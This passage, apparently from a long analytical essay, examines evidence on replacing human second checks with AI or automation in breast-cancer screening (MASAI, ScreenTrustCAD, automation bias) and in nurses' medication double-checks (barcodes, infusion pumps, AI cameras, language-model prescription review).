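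European guidelines recommend double reading because it finds more cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis that put the gain at 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which used 257,671 Danish mammograms, the first reader alone found 63.7% of the cancers that came to light within two years, while two readers with arbitration found 73.9%, with no more false alarms.

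If the second Danish reader had been as good as the first and their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have found 87% of cancers. Putting the actual figure into the joint-miss formula gives an error correlation of about 0.56. Arbitration explains part of this, since it can dismiss a cancer that one reader spotted. Much of the rest probably comes from cancers that nobody could have seen. Lång and colleagues report that only 20–30% of interval cancers (those diagnosed between a negative screen and the next scheduled one) had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

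Most American clinics use one reader. The United States has no national screening programme to organise a second reading, and insurers generally pay for only one. American women are often screened every year, while Europeans typically wait two or three, so the next screen can find a missed cancer sooner. American radiologists also recall far more women. The recall rate was 8.4% in a data set that NEJM Clinician summarised, compared with 1.9% with double reading in southwest Sweden. A lone reader who recalls four times as many women will catch some of the cancers that a colleague would have caught, but will also raise many more false alarms.

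### Computer-aided detection in the United States

Computer-aided detection (CAD) was supposed to give a radiologist working alone some of the benefit of a second reader. This older software marks places on a mammogram that might be cancer, and the radiologist decides whether to follow them up. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, but few clinics used it until Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2008 radiologists used CAD on 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms, and puts its cost at more than $400 million a year.

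Studies of ordinary clinics found little benefit from computer-aided detection (CAD). Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), as reported in Contemporary OB/GYN, compared 43 facilities, seven of which used CAD. With CAD, cancer detection stayed the same and biopsies rose by 19.7%. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly clear, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. The later analysis in NEJM Clinician covered 1.6 million mammograms and found slightly more recalls with no gain in sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers find.

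Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Clinics that buy the software may differ from clinics that don't, so the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD provide a better comparison. They found 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup, but they cite evidence that radiologists more often overlook a visible cancer if CAD has failed to mark it.

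The marks were also hard to use. On the most optimistic view, for every 1,000 women screened, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false CAD marks to find one additional cancer.

A randomised trial in England, reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), had a better result. Most of the 31,057 women had their mammograms read both by two readers and by one reader using computer-aided detection (CAD). Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with two readers and 3.9% with one reader and CAD.

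The American studies compared CAD with no help, while the English trial compared it with a second person. But if CAD added nothing to a lone reader, the lone readers in England should have done worse than the pairs. Perhaps readers in a trial looked at the marks more carefully than radiologists whose clinics earned extra money for switching the software on.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a newer system, Transpara, in southwest Sweden. Its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, including earlier mammograms on which radiologists had overlooked a visible cancer. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

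In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For examinations scored 8 or higher, they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas, but only after reading the images without them. They had instructions to recall women whose scores were in the highest 1% unless the AI was obviously wrong.

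Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the reading workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
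| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened and did 44% fewer readings. Radiologists read mammograms quickly, so this saves less time than one might expect. Lång and colleagues estimate that, at 50 mammograms an hour, screening 40,000 women this way saves one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

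The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, the ones that screening failed to catch in time. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening if it raised this rate by at most 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%. It did not show that AI prevents interval cancers, although Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presents the 12% as an established reduction.

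Unlike the 1981 comparison of cockpit crews, MASAI had a limit set in advance and enough cases to test it. The choice of limit is still a value judgement. In a group of this size, a 20% increase would have meant about 19 more women with an interval cancer, which the researchers were prepared to weigh against the reduction in work.

The improvement in sensitivity is harder to interpret. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so although radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Random assignment should have put roughly equal numbers of women with cancer in each group. Apart from chance, the other 65 must be cancers that would have stayed hidden until the next screening or later, or that would never have caused trouble. Sensitivity counts both kinds as successes, even though finding a dangerous cancer years early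 can save a life and treating a harmless one only does damage.

The types of cancer found give some indication of how useful the extra detection is. The AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, against 6 in the other group. It did not have more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless, than the other group. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, which usually grows slowly. If the extra detection is useful, women in the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers at later screenings.

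### Where MASAI kept two readers

MASAI kept two readers for the riskiest scans. Lång and colleagues broke down the results for the first 80,000 women, half of whom had AI-supported screening. In that half, the AI gave 2,875 scans a risk score of 10. Two radiologists read each of these scans, which made up 7% of the total but contained 208 of the 244 cancers found (85%). The scans read by one radiologist contained the other 36 cancers, only six of which were among the 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7.

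The trial gave every reader in the AI group the system's output and also removed the second reader for low-scoring scans. No group had AI and two readers for every scan, so the results cannot separate the benefit of the AI output from any harm done by removing the second reader. They also do not show what would happen if a programme removed the second reader for every scan.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* allows a rough estimate of the harm. It tested an AI system with the same kind of score on 949 cancers that screening had found, and 69 of them scored below 10. For 21 of those 69, only one of the two radiologists had been suspicious. If the programme had dropped one reader at random for scans scoring below 10, it would have missed about half of the 21, or roughly 1% of all the cancers it found. This loss is small, and the remaining reader might avoid some of it if they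 could see the AI's marks.

The Norwegian figures also show that the AI and the radiologists tend to miss the same cancers. The AI gave its highest score, 10, to 93% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 122 (40%) of the 305 interval cancers, which two radiologists had let through. If any lower score counts as a miss, the error correlation between the AI and the pair of radiologists is 0.56, about the same as between the two Danish readers. Some of this correlation comes from cancers that were not yet visible at screening, which no reader could have found. A radiologist would still have had to recognise the 122 cancers that scored 10, because most women who get that score are healthy, which makes it much weaker evidence of cancer than a decision to recall.

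### AI in place of one reader

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) tested outright replacement in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. In their trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women at the Stockholm hospital, without seeing each other's verdicts. A suspicion by any of the three led to a consensus meeting, where the radiologists could see the AI's output. The researchers then worked out what each combination of readers would have found:

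| First readers | Sent to consensus | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The AI was the only reader to flag 19 of the cancers. It missed 23 that a radiologist had flagged. The first radiologist caught 15 of those, and only the second caught the other eight. Replacing the second radiologist with the AI would therefore have added 19 detections and lost eight. These figures leave out the cancers that all three readers missed, so they are not enough to calculate an error correlation.

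The table has a row for one radiologist and AI, but a second radiologist also read nearly every scan, and this affected the consensus meetings. When only the AI flagged a scan, the people in the meeting knew that two colleagues had seen nothing. They recalled 4.6% of these women, compared with 14.2% when only a radiologist flagged the scan, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. Yet 22% of the women recalled because of the AI had cancer, against 3.4% of those recalled because of a radiologist. Multiplying the rates gives about one cancer found for every 100 scans flagged by the AI alone, and one for every 200 flagged by a radiologist alone.

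The pattern was the same when two readers agreed. Radiologists at the meetings recalled 57.2% of the women flagged by two radiologists but not the AI, and 2.5% of those recalled had cancer. They recalled only 38.6% of those flagged by one radiologist and the AI, and 25% of those recalled had cancer, as Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports. The radiologists evidently gave the AI's suspicions too little weight. Some of the women they did not recall may have had cancers that appeared later, but the trial does not allow a comparison of interval cancers between the combinations because all three readers assessed every woman.

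In the Danish study, replacing the first reader with AI also raised the share of scans that needed arbitration from 2.9% to 4.0% or 5.1%, depending on the AI's threshold. AI and a human reader together found 74.6% or 76.2% of cancers, compared with 73.9% for two human readers. Resolving a disagreement takes longer than a first reading, so the extra arbitration uses up part of the time saved.

Later reports also support replacing one reader with AI. In 2024, Dembrower announced that cancer detection rose and recalls fell after AI fully replaced one reader in real-world screening (AuntMinnie, *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings*, 2024). In a Dutch study by Mann and colleagues, one reader plus AI found more cancers than two readers (AuntMinnie, *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening*).

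Another Dutch team, led by Verboom, had radiologists read only the scans on which the AI was uncertain. This cut their work by 38% without changing detection or recalls. In AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom said that radiologists also made more mistakes on those scans, so a radiologist who reads only what the AI is uncertain about will mostly get scans that people find hard.

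Averaging these results would be a mistake. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study but advised against using the pooled result, because the three studies tested different things. MASAI removed a reader from some scans, ScreenTrustCAD compared teams of readers, and the Korean study gave AI to radiologists who already worked alone.

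National programmes have not settled on one design. Germany's programme requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* tested AI there as an addition to both. In February 2025, the British government announced EDITH, a trial with nearly 700,000 women. An American trial with 400,000 participants began in October 2025 and should have its main results in 2028, according to BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*. It adds AI to ordinary American reading, so it will provide little evidence about what is lost when AI replaces a second person.

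### Radiologists misled by AI

In ScreenTrustCAD, the first readers could not see the AI's output, so it could not mislead them. In MASAI they could, and Lång and colleagues hoped that high scores would make readers look harder and low scores would lead them to raise fewer false alarms. The researchers concluded that automation bias had done no harm because false alarms did not increase. That result covers only wrong alarms, and the interval cancers are better evidence on whether readers stop looking when the AI raises no alarm.

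Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied both dangers in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with AI while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these without AI and 39% with it. The readers also fixed their eyes on fewer points per second when reading with AI.

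Suppose an AI misses 20% of cancers and the radiologist acts on all the ones it finds. If the radiologist misses 29% of the cancers the AI missed, 5.8% of all cancers get past both. If automation bias raised that 29% to 61%, 12.2% of all cancers would get past both, about twice as many.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in real screening. The readers had little experience using AI, as Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. All the readers read the cases without AI first, and no comparison group read them twice without it.

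On 14 scans of healthy women that the AI had wrongly flagged, readers raised fewer false alarms with AI than without, although they would have raised more if they had simply followed it. They may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would also lower the number of cancers they caught. Another possibility is that the scores shown with the AI's marks reassured them when they were low. In one example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI scored its marks on a healthy woman's scan at 35% or less, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two.

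An earlier experiment found that experience offers only partial protection. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists had to choose a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks:

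| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never rated these scans without suggestions, so some of the difference could come from harder cases. Diagnostic Imaging mentions this limitation. Choosing the wrong category is also less serious than missing a cancer, because several categories can lead to the same decision.

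In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists were more accurate overall when they used AI. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This shift in attention may explain both the benefit and the harm of using AI. It is efficient if the AI has marked the right area, but a cancer elsewhere gets less attention than it would without AI.

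Programmes can reduce the risk by having radiologists form their own opinion before they open the AI's output, as the breast radiologist Pesapane advises in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* In MASAI, radiologists did this before seeing the AI's marks, but they had already seen its scores. In the American trial, radiologists see a one-page AI report first when they open an examination.

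### Do doctors lose skill?

Automation bias affects doctors while they are using AI, but long use might also make them worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

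Chance is an unlikely explanation, but this was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI. The patients were different before and after, and the doctors were busier, since the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than before it was introduced. Either they had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the pace of work. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took thousands of examinations to learn, so the doctors may instead have paid less attention on days without AI.

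MASAI allows a crude check on whether working with AI damaged radiologists' unaided reading, because the same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which. If it had, detection in the double-reading group should have fallen as the trial went on. The rate was 5.1 cancers per 1,000 among the first 40,000 women in that group and, by subtraction from the final totals, about 4.6 per 1,000 among the remaining 13,000. The difference is about six cancers, well within chance. In the AI group the rate rose from 6.1 to about 7.2, and Hernström and colleagues suggest the radiologists may have been learning to use the system. The trial would have missed a small loss of skill, and it lasted only 20 months.

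### What else the second radiologist does

Independent detection improved in both MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD. Both trials also kept the consensus meeting, which preserved joint judgement. In MASAI, 3.8% of AI-supported screenings led to a consensus meeting, compared with 3.7% of screenings with double reading. Lång and colleagues had expected more meetings with AI support, since readers who work alone might be anxious.

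When AI replaces the second radiologist, fewer doctors have to agree to a normal result. With double reading, two radiologists are responsible for that result. In MASAI, only one was responsible for more than nine in ten women in the AI group. Lång and colleagues point out that a radiologist still makes the final decision, which satisfies existing legal requirements. If AI read alone, as in one row of the ScreenTrustCAD table, most women would get a normal result that no doctor had checked. Dembrower and colleagues note that this raises questions about medical responsibility and whether the public would accept it.

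Double reading leaves a record of what each radiologist missed, which can reveal over time that a colleague's work is slipping. The second reader is unlikely to notice that the first looks ill or tired, though, because the two do not need to sit together. Radiologists differ a good deal; in a study that Dembrower and colleagues cite, the least sensitive quarter had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. With one reader, a woman's result depends more on which radiologist she gets. A programme could use the AI's verdicts to monitor its readers instead, provided somebody examines the disagreements.

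The second radiologist also provided a backup for when the AI software failed. In MASAI, software failures left 342 women's scans without an AI analysis, so two radiologists read each scan, as usual. The hospital could do this easily because half of the women in the trial had double reading anyway. A programme that had cut its staff to match the reduced workload would struggle if the software failed for a week.

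Training is the least studied of these functions. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. This rule excluded just one of the 16 radiologists, but it would affect everyone new to the job. Under double reading, beginners can practise on ordinary scans because a colleague also reads each one. MASAI's rules would limit them to the scans that scored 10, of which one in 14 showed a cancer, compared with about one in 160 overall. Beginners who learn on these scans may come to expect cancer too often and recall too many healthy women.

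Inexperienced radiologists were the most easily misled in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which is a risk if beginners compare their verdicts with the AI's instead of a colleague's. An AI's mark also shows where to look without explaining why. In an editorial that AuntMinnie quotes, Clauser asks for particular care in preparing residents and young radiologists for automation bias.

### When the software or the scanner changes

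A trial tests one version of the software on particular scanners. MASAI used one manufacturer's scanners and ScreenTrustCAD another's. ScreenTrustCAD also excluded 2,763 women with breast implants because nobody had validated its AI for them. Even on familiar equipment, the results can differ from what researchers expect. Dembrower and colleagues used older mammograms from two Stockholm hospitals to set the AI's threshold so that a radiologist and AI would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. In the trial, a radiologist and AI found 4% more. This error was harmless, but they could instead have found fewer cancers than expected.

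Updating the AI can change which women get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave 87.1% of the cancers found by screening a score of 10, and the newer one gave 93.5% that score. Under MASAI's rules, the update would halve the share of these cancers that only one radiologist sees. The two versions performed about equally on interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, at 45.0% and 44.5%.

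This update was an improvement, but a bad update might go unnoticed. In the editorial that Hall quotes, Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after an update to the AI or the scanner. In 2023, Dembrower and colleagues wrote that no quality-assurance protocols existed to detect and correct such changes.

If two radiologists kept reading a random sample of the low-scoring scans, they would find too few cancers to detect anything but a disastrous failure of the AI. These scans contained only about one cancer per 1,000 in MASAI, so a 5% sample in a programme that screens 100,000 women would include about five. Clauser recommends regularly testing the AI on a separate set of cases that represents each institution's own patients. Such a set can include hundreds of known cancers, so it would show a decline in the AI's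 performance much sooner, as long as the hospital adds new images whenever it replaces a scanner.

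## Second checks of medicines by nurses and pharmacists

When two nurses check a medicine, the second usually leaves only a signature, which doesn't show whether that nurse recalculated the dose or just glanced at the syringe. In double reading, by contrast, each radiologist records a verdict, so a screening programme can work out what the second one adds.

Hospitals require this second check for a long list of medicines. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All required the check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, while 78% required it for children's medicines and 77% for intravenous medicines. Halligan and colleagues suspect that the lists grow after accidents, so that one error with an intravenous fluid puts all such fluids on the list. Westbrook (2026),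 in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, traces the practice to American hospitals in the 1960s, which borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering without testing whether it reduced errors.

### Independent and primed checks

Suppose a child who weighs 12 kg needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the vial contains 50 mg per ml. The right volume is 3.6 ml, but the first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kg and draws up 6.3 ml. In an independent double check, the second nurse reads the prescription and the weight from the chart, works out 3.6 ml without knowing the first nurse's answer, and then looks at the syringe. They also check the vial and the patient's identity against the prescription. Since the two volumes differ, both nurses go back to the chart.

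In the weaker form, a primed check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and asks a colleague to confirm that a weight of 21 kilos calls for 6.3 ml. The colleague redoes the sum and agrees, because the arithmetic is correct and the mistake is in a number the first nurse supplied. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), therefore warns staff not to tell the second person what to expect.

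Independent checking helps more with some errors than with others. ISMP distinguishes slips that one person makes on their own, such as a miscalculation, from errors caused by a confusing label or package. A second person rarely makes the same slip but can easily misread the same label, so the correlation between the two checkers' errors should be low for slips and high for confusing labels.

### What nurses did in a children's hospital

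Westbrook's team followed 298 nurses in a Sydney children's hospital while they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked the dose then compared it with the child's chart.

Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses and explained step by step how to do one. Nurses did an independent check for only 36 (1%). They did a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the other 6.5%. The nurses knew somebody was watching, so independent checks may be even rarer on an ordinary day.

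Where policy required the check, the team found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without. Both rates are high because the team counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from timing. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check (95% confidence interval 35% lower to 21% higher). A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one, because only 231 doses went without a full check. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which adds up to 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital, or about 17 eight-hour shifts.

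For the other 1,577 doses, checking was optional, and nurses asked a colleague to check 416. The checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the unchecked doses, and the difference remained significant after adjustment. Almost all the optional checks were primed too, so independence cannot explain the lower error rate. Nurses may ask for a check when they have a particular doubt, which a colleague can settle even after hearing the first answer. The benefit would then come more from joint judgement than from independent detection. Nurses who ask may also be more careful in general, in ways the adjustment did not capture.

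Westbrook also cites an American paediatric intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and nearly 38,000 doses, the rate of reported errors did not change significantly. This evidence is weaker than it looks because removing a person who might notice errors can also reduce the number of reports, as with the near-collisions that airline crews reported.

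The wider literature has a similar gap. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies, three of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link and the third measured only whether nurses complied. None of the 13 examined harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. In most of this research, it is therefore unclear whether double checking was ineffective or was not done properly.

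### When the check really is independent

In 2026, Westbrook's team published a simulation trial in which nurses did check independently. The 82 nurses, from two children's hospitals, worked in pairs to prepare medicines with planted errors. They sometimes checked alone and sometimes used an independent double check, in random order.

| Share of planted errors found | Single check | Independent double check |
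|---|---:|---:|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The gains for nurses overall and for experienced nurses were statistically significant, but the drop for less experienced nurses could be due to chance. The double check took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

Two nurses who each miss 33.7% of errors would together find 89% if their misses were unrelated. Pairs actually found 77.7%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between their misses, but some of the shortfall came from social loafing. Early-career nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when checking in pairs. That figure probably describes each nurse's own performance, because pairs found more errors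 than single nurses did.

Other experiments show that a check's effectiveness depends on the kind of error. In a simulation by Douglass and colleagues, which ISMP summarises, double checks caught every wrong vial, while single checks caught 54%. Double checks caught only 33% of errors in calculating the dose, and single checks caught 9%. A small change to the checklist can also make a weak check much better. In another simulation that ISMP cites, second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identifiers.

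Second checks in pharmacies have done better, catching 95% of errors in two studies on ISMP's list. A hospital medication safety officer told Halligan and colleagues that independent checking comes naturally to pharmacy staff, who do it routinely. A hospital that replaces a pharmacy check based on evidence from wards could therefore lose a much more effective check than it expects.

### Barcodes and pumps

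A barcode scanner compares the codes on the patient's wristband and the medicine's package with the electronic order, and warns the nurse if they do not match. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* cites four systematic reviews, which suggest that scanning may reduce errors of drug, dose, patient and route but does little to reduce timing errors. Results varied considerably between hospitals. ISMP considers scanning more reliable than a second person for confirming that the right patient is getting the right drug and dose. Some hospitals already use scanning in place of a second checker. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, pharmacists at a children's hospital said that scanning saved time by replacing a colleague's manual check.

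But the scanner identifies only the package, and the patient may receive a different drug or dose from the one on the label. In the example above, it would have approved the vial no matter how much the nurse drew from it. Therapeutic Research Center's *Optimizing Safety With Bar-Code Scanning* warns that a scanner cannot stop a nurse from giving a whole tablet when the order is for half, and that it may miss a pharmacy label stuck on the wrong medicine. If the doctor ordered the wrong drug, the scanner will approve it because it matches the order.

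Nurses can also skip the scan. *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit* (Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau, 2025) reports compliance of 58%, 33% and 50% in the first three months of 2024. The unit wanted every nurse to scan at least 95% of the time.

Infusion pumps with dose limits catch some errors that a scanner misses. The pump stores a drug library and alerts the nurse when a programmed dose is outside the permitted range, but it cannot detect a wrong dose within that range. As *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* notes, it also relies on the nurse to enter the right information and connect it to the right patient. ISMP suggests that a second person may be the best safeguard against wrong pump settings and mixed-up lines. Hospitals can avoid much of the manual entry by having the electronic order program the pump.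 Borrelli and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Human Error*, found that this reduced administration errors by 15.4% to 54.8%.

### AI cameras and prescription review

Newer systems use AI to look at the medicine itself. *Wearable cameras allow AI to detect medication errors*, from the University of Washington, describes a head-worn camera that watches staff draw drugs into syringes. The system detected 99.6% of vial swaps and correctly passed 98.8% of draws without a swap. If one draw in 100 used the wrong vial, 1,000 draws would produce about 10 correct alarms and 12 false ones. If only one in 1,000 did, there would be about 12 false alarms for each correct one, and staff might start to ignore them.

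The camera identifies a vial by its size, shape, cap colour and print size, not by reading the words on it. People also confuse vials that look alike, so the camera may miss some of the same swaps that a tired anaesthetist misses. Developers have since tried a cheaper head-mounted camera in eight surgical sessions, but *Low-cost head-mounted camera system for medication-error detection* covers its hardware and usability, not its accuracy. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* reports that image recognition of pills in pharmacies has exceeded 98% accuracy. These systems can confirm that a pill matches its label but cannot determine whether the patient should take it.

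In prescription review, a pharmacist checks the doctor's decision. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, pharmacists caught 55% of errors alone and 98% with a language model that ran on the hospital's own network. There was almost no increase in false alarms, and the average review time fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12. Giving the model exact drug information reduced its hallucination rate, a measure of how often it made things up, from 19.7% to 4.7%, so pharmacists still had some of the model's errors to catch.

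*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* used a harder test, with 91 error scenarios from 16 specialties, and its results were less impressive. A pharmacist with AI did better than either alone but was only 61% accurate. For errors that could cause serious harm, the pair was 1.5 times as accurate as the pharmacist alone. Both studies support using AI alongside a pharmacist, but not in place of one.

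*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system on the records of 277 patients in north-west England. When the system failed, it was usually because it misjudged the context, not because it lacked knowledge of drugs. For example, it applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient, or misunderstood how care works in practice. A pharmacist who knows the patient should be less prone to these errors, so the two may complement each other well. That benefit is lost if the pharmacist stops checking whenever the AI raises no alert. *When Silence Signals Safety* describes this danger, which is a form of the automation bias also seen in radiologists.

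### May a machine count as the second checker?

American rules on blood transfusion have conflicted on whether a scanner can replace a second checker. In 2010, *Patient ID Verification*, part of a quality measure from the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, accepted automated identification in place of one of the two people who verify the patient. VHA (2005), which covers operating rooms in veterans' hospitals, stated that scanning the blood never replaces the two-person check. Scanners are best at matching a bag to a patient, so the Joint Commission's rule probably lets few additional errors through, but it leaves one person accountable for the transfusion instead of two.

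English hospitals have more freedom. According to Halligan and colleagues, the Royal College of Nursing says that no regulation requires double-checking except for complex calculations. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* advises hospitals to map each step and assess its risks before choosing between a single check and an independent second one.

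For controlled drugs, the second nurse is also there to deter theft. A witness can make morphine harder to steal without recalculating the dose, so requiring a second nurse's consent can work even when the check detects no errors. Nurses also told researchers that a colleague's check reassures them because they share the responsibility. In Sydney, nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for an optional check. These checks give them a chance to learn, which a scanner does not.

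### A check on paper and a check performed

A hospital's policy can require a second check, and its records can contain two signatures, even if the second person did nothing that could reveal an error. Children's Hospital Association's *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (2021) describes software that locked the computer until a second nurse signed. This guaranteed a signature, but the hospital's team came to doubt that the check protected patients. In England, 63% of the policies that Halligan and colleagues read called for independent checks, but only 26% explained how to achieve independence or why it matters. Of the 48 medication safety officers they surveyed, 4% thought staff always followed the policy.

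Whether a machine would catch more errors than a second nurse can depend on whether nurses check independently. ISMP gives the example of a 10% error rate that falls to 0.5% when an independent check catches 95% of errors. If only 1% of checks are independent, as in Sydney, and the others catch nothing, the rate falls only to 9.9%. A scanner that catches a fifth of errors would lower it to 8%, which is sixteen times the rate with the check as prescribed but lower than the rate with the check nurses actually perform.

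A hospital cannot tell from signatures whether its second checks are independent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, warn that a documented check may not have been independent, and found that nurses skip checks when they are busy, cannot find a colleague or consider the risk low. To find out whether checks are independent, someone has to observe them and record what the second nurse knew before looking at the syringe. This need not take long, because if none of 50 observed checks is independent, the true share of independent checks is probably below 6%.

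The hospital can plant errors in a simulation to measure how many people catch, which observing their checks doesn't show. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check, and only 48% checked the dosage. About 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate the catch rate to within ten percentage points. The planted errors should include wrong doses and pump settings as well as wrong drugs, because a scanner replaces the second nurse's check for only some of these errors.

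Hospitals should also record every time the second checker changes what the patient would have received. Infusion pumps already keep such records. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions and separated the alerts that nurses overrode from the alerts that led them to reprogram the pump. A low count can mean that the first nurse rarely makes mistakes or that the second rarely looks, so the hospital needs the planted errors to interpret it.

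The hospital should then run the machine alongside both nurses for a while to see which errors each misses. If the second nurse catches no extra errors with tablets but still catches wrong pump settings, the hospital can drop the second nurse's check for tablets and keep it for pumps. After the change, the hospital should continue to observe a sample of doses instead of relying on incident reports.

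## Removing the human approver from code review

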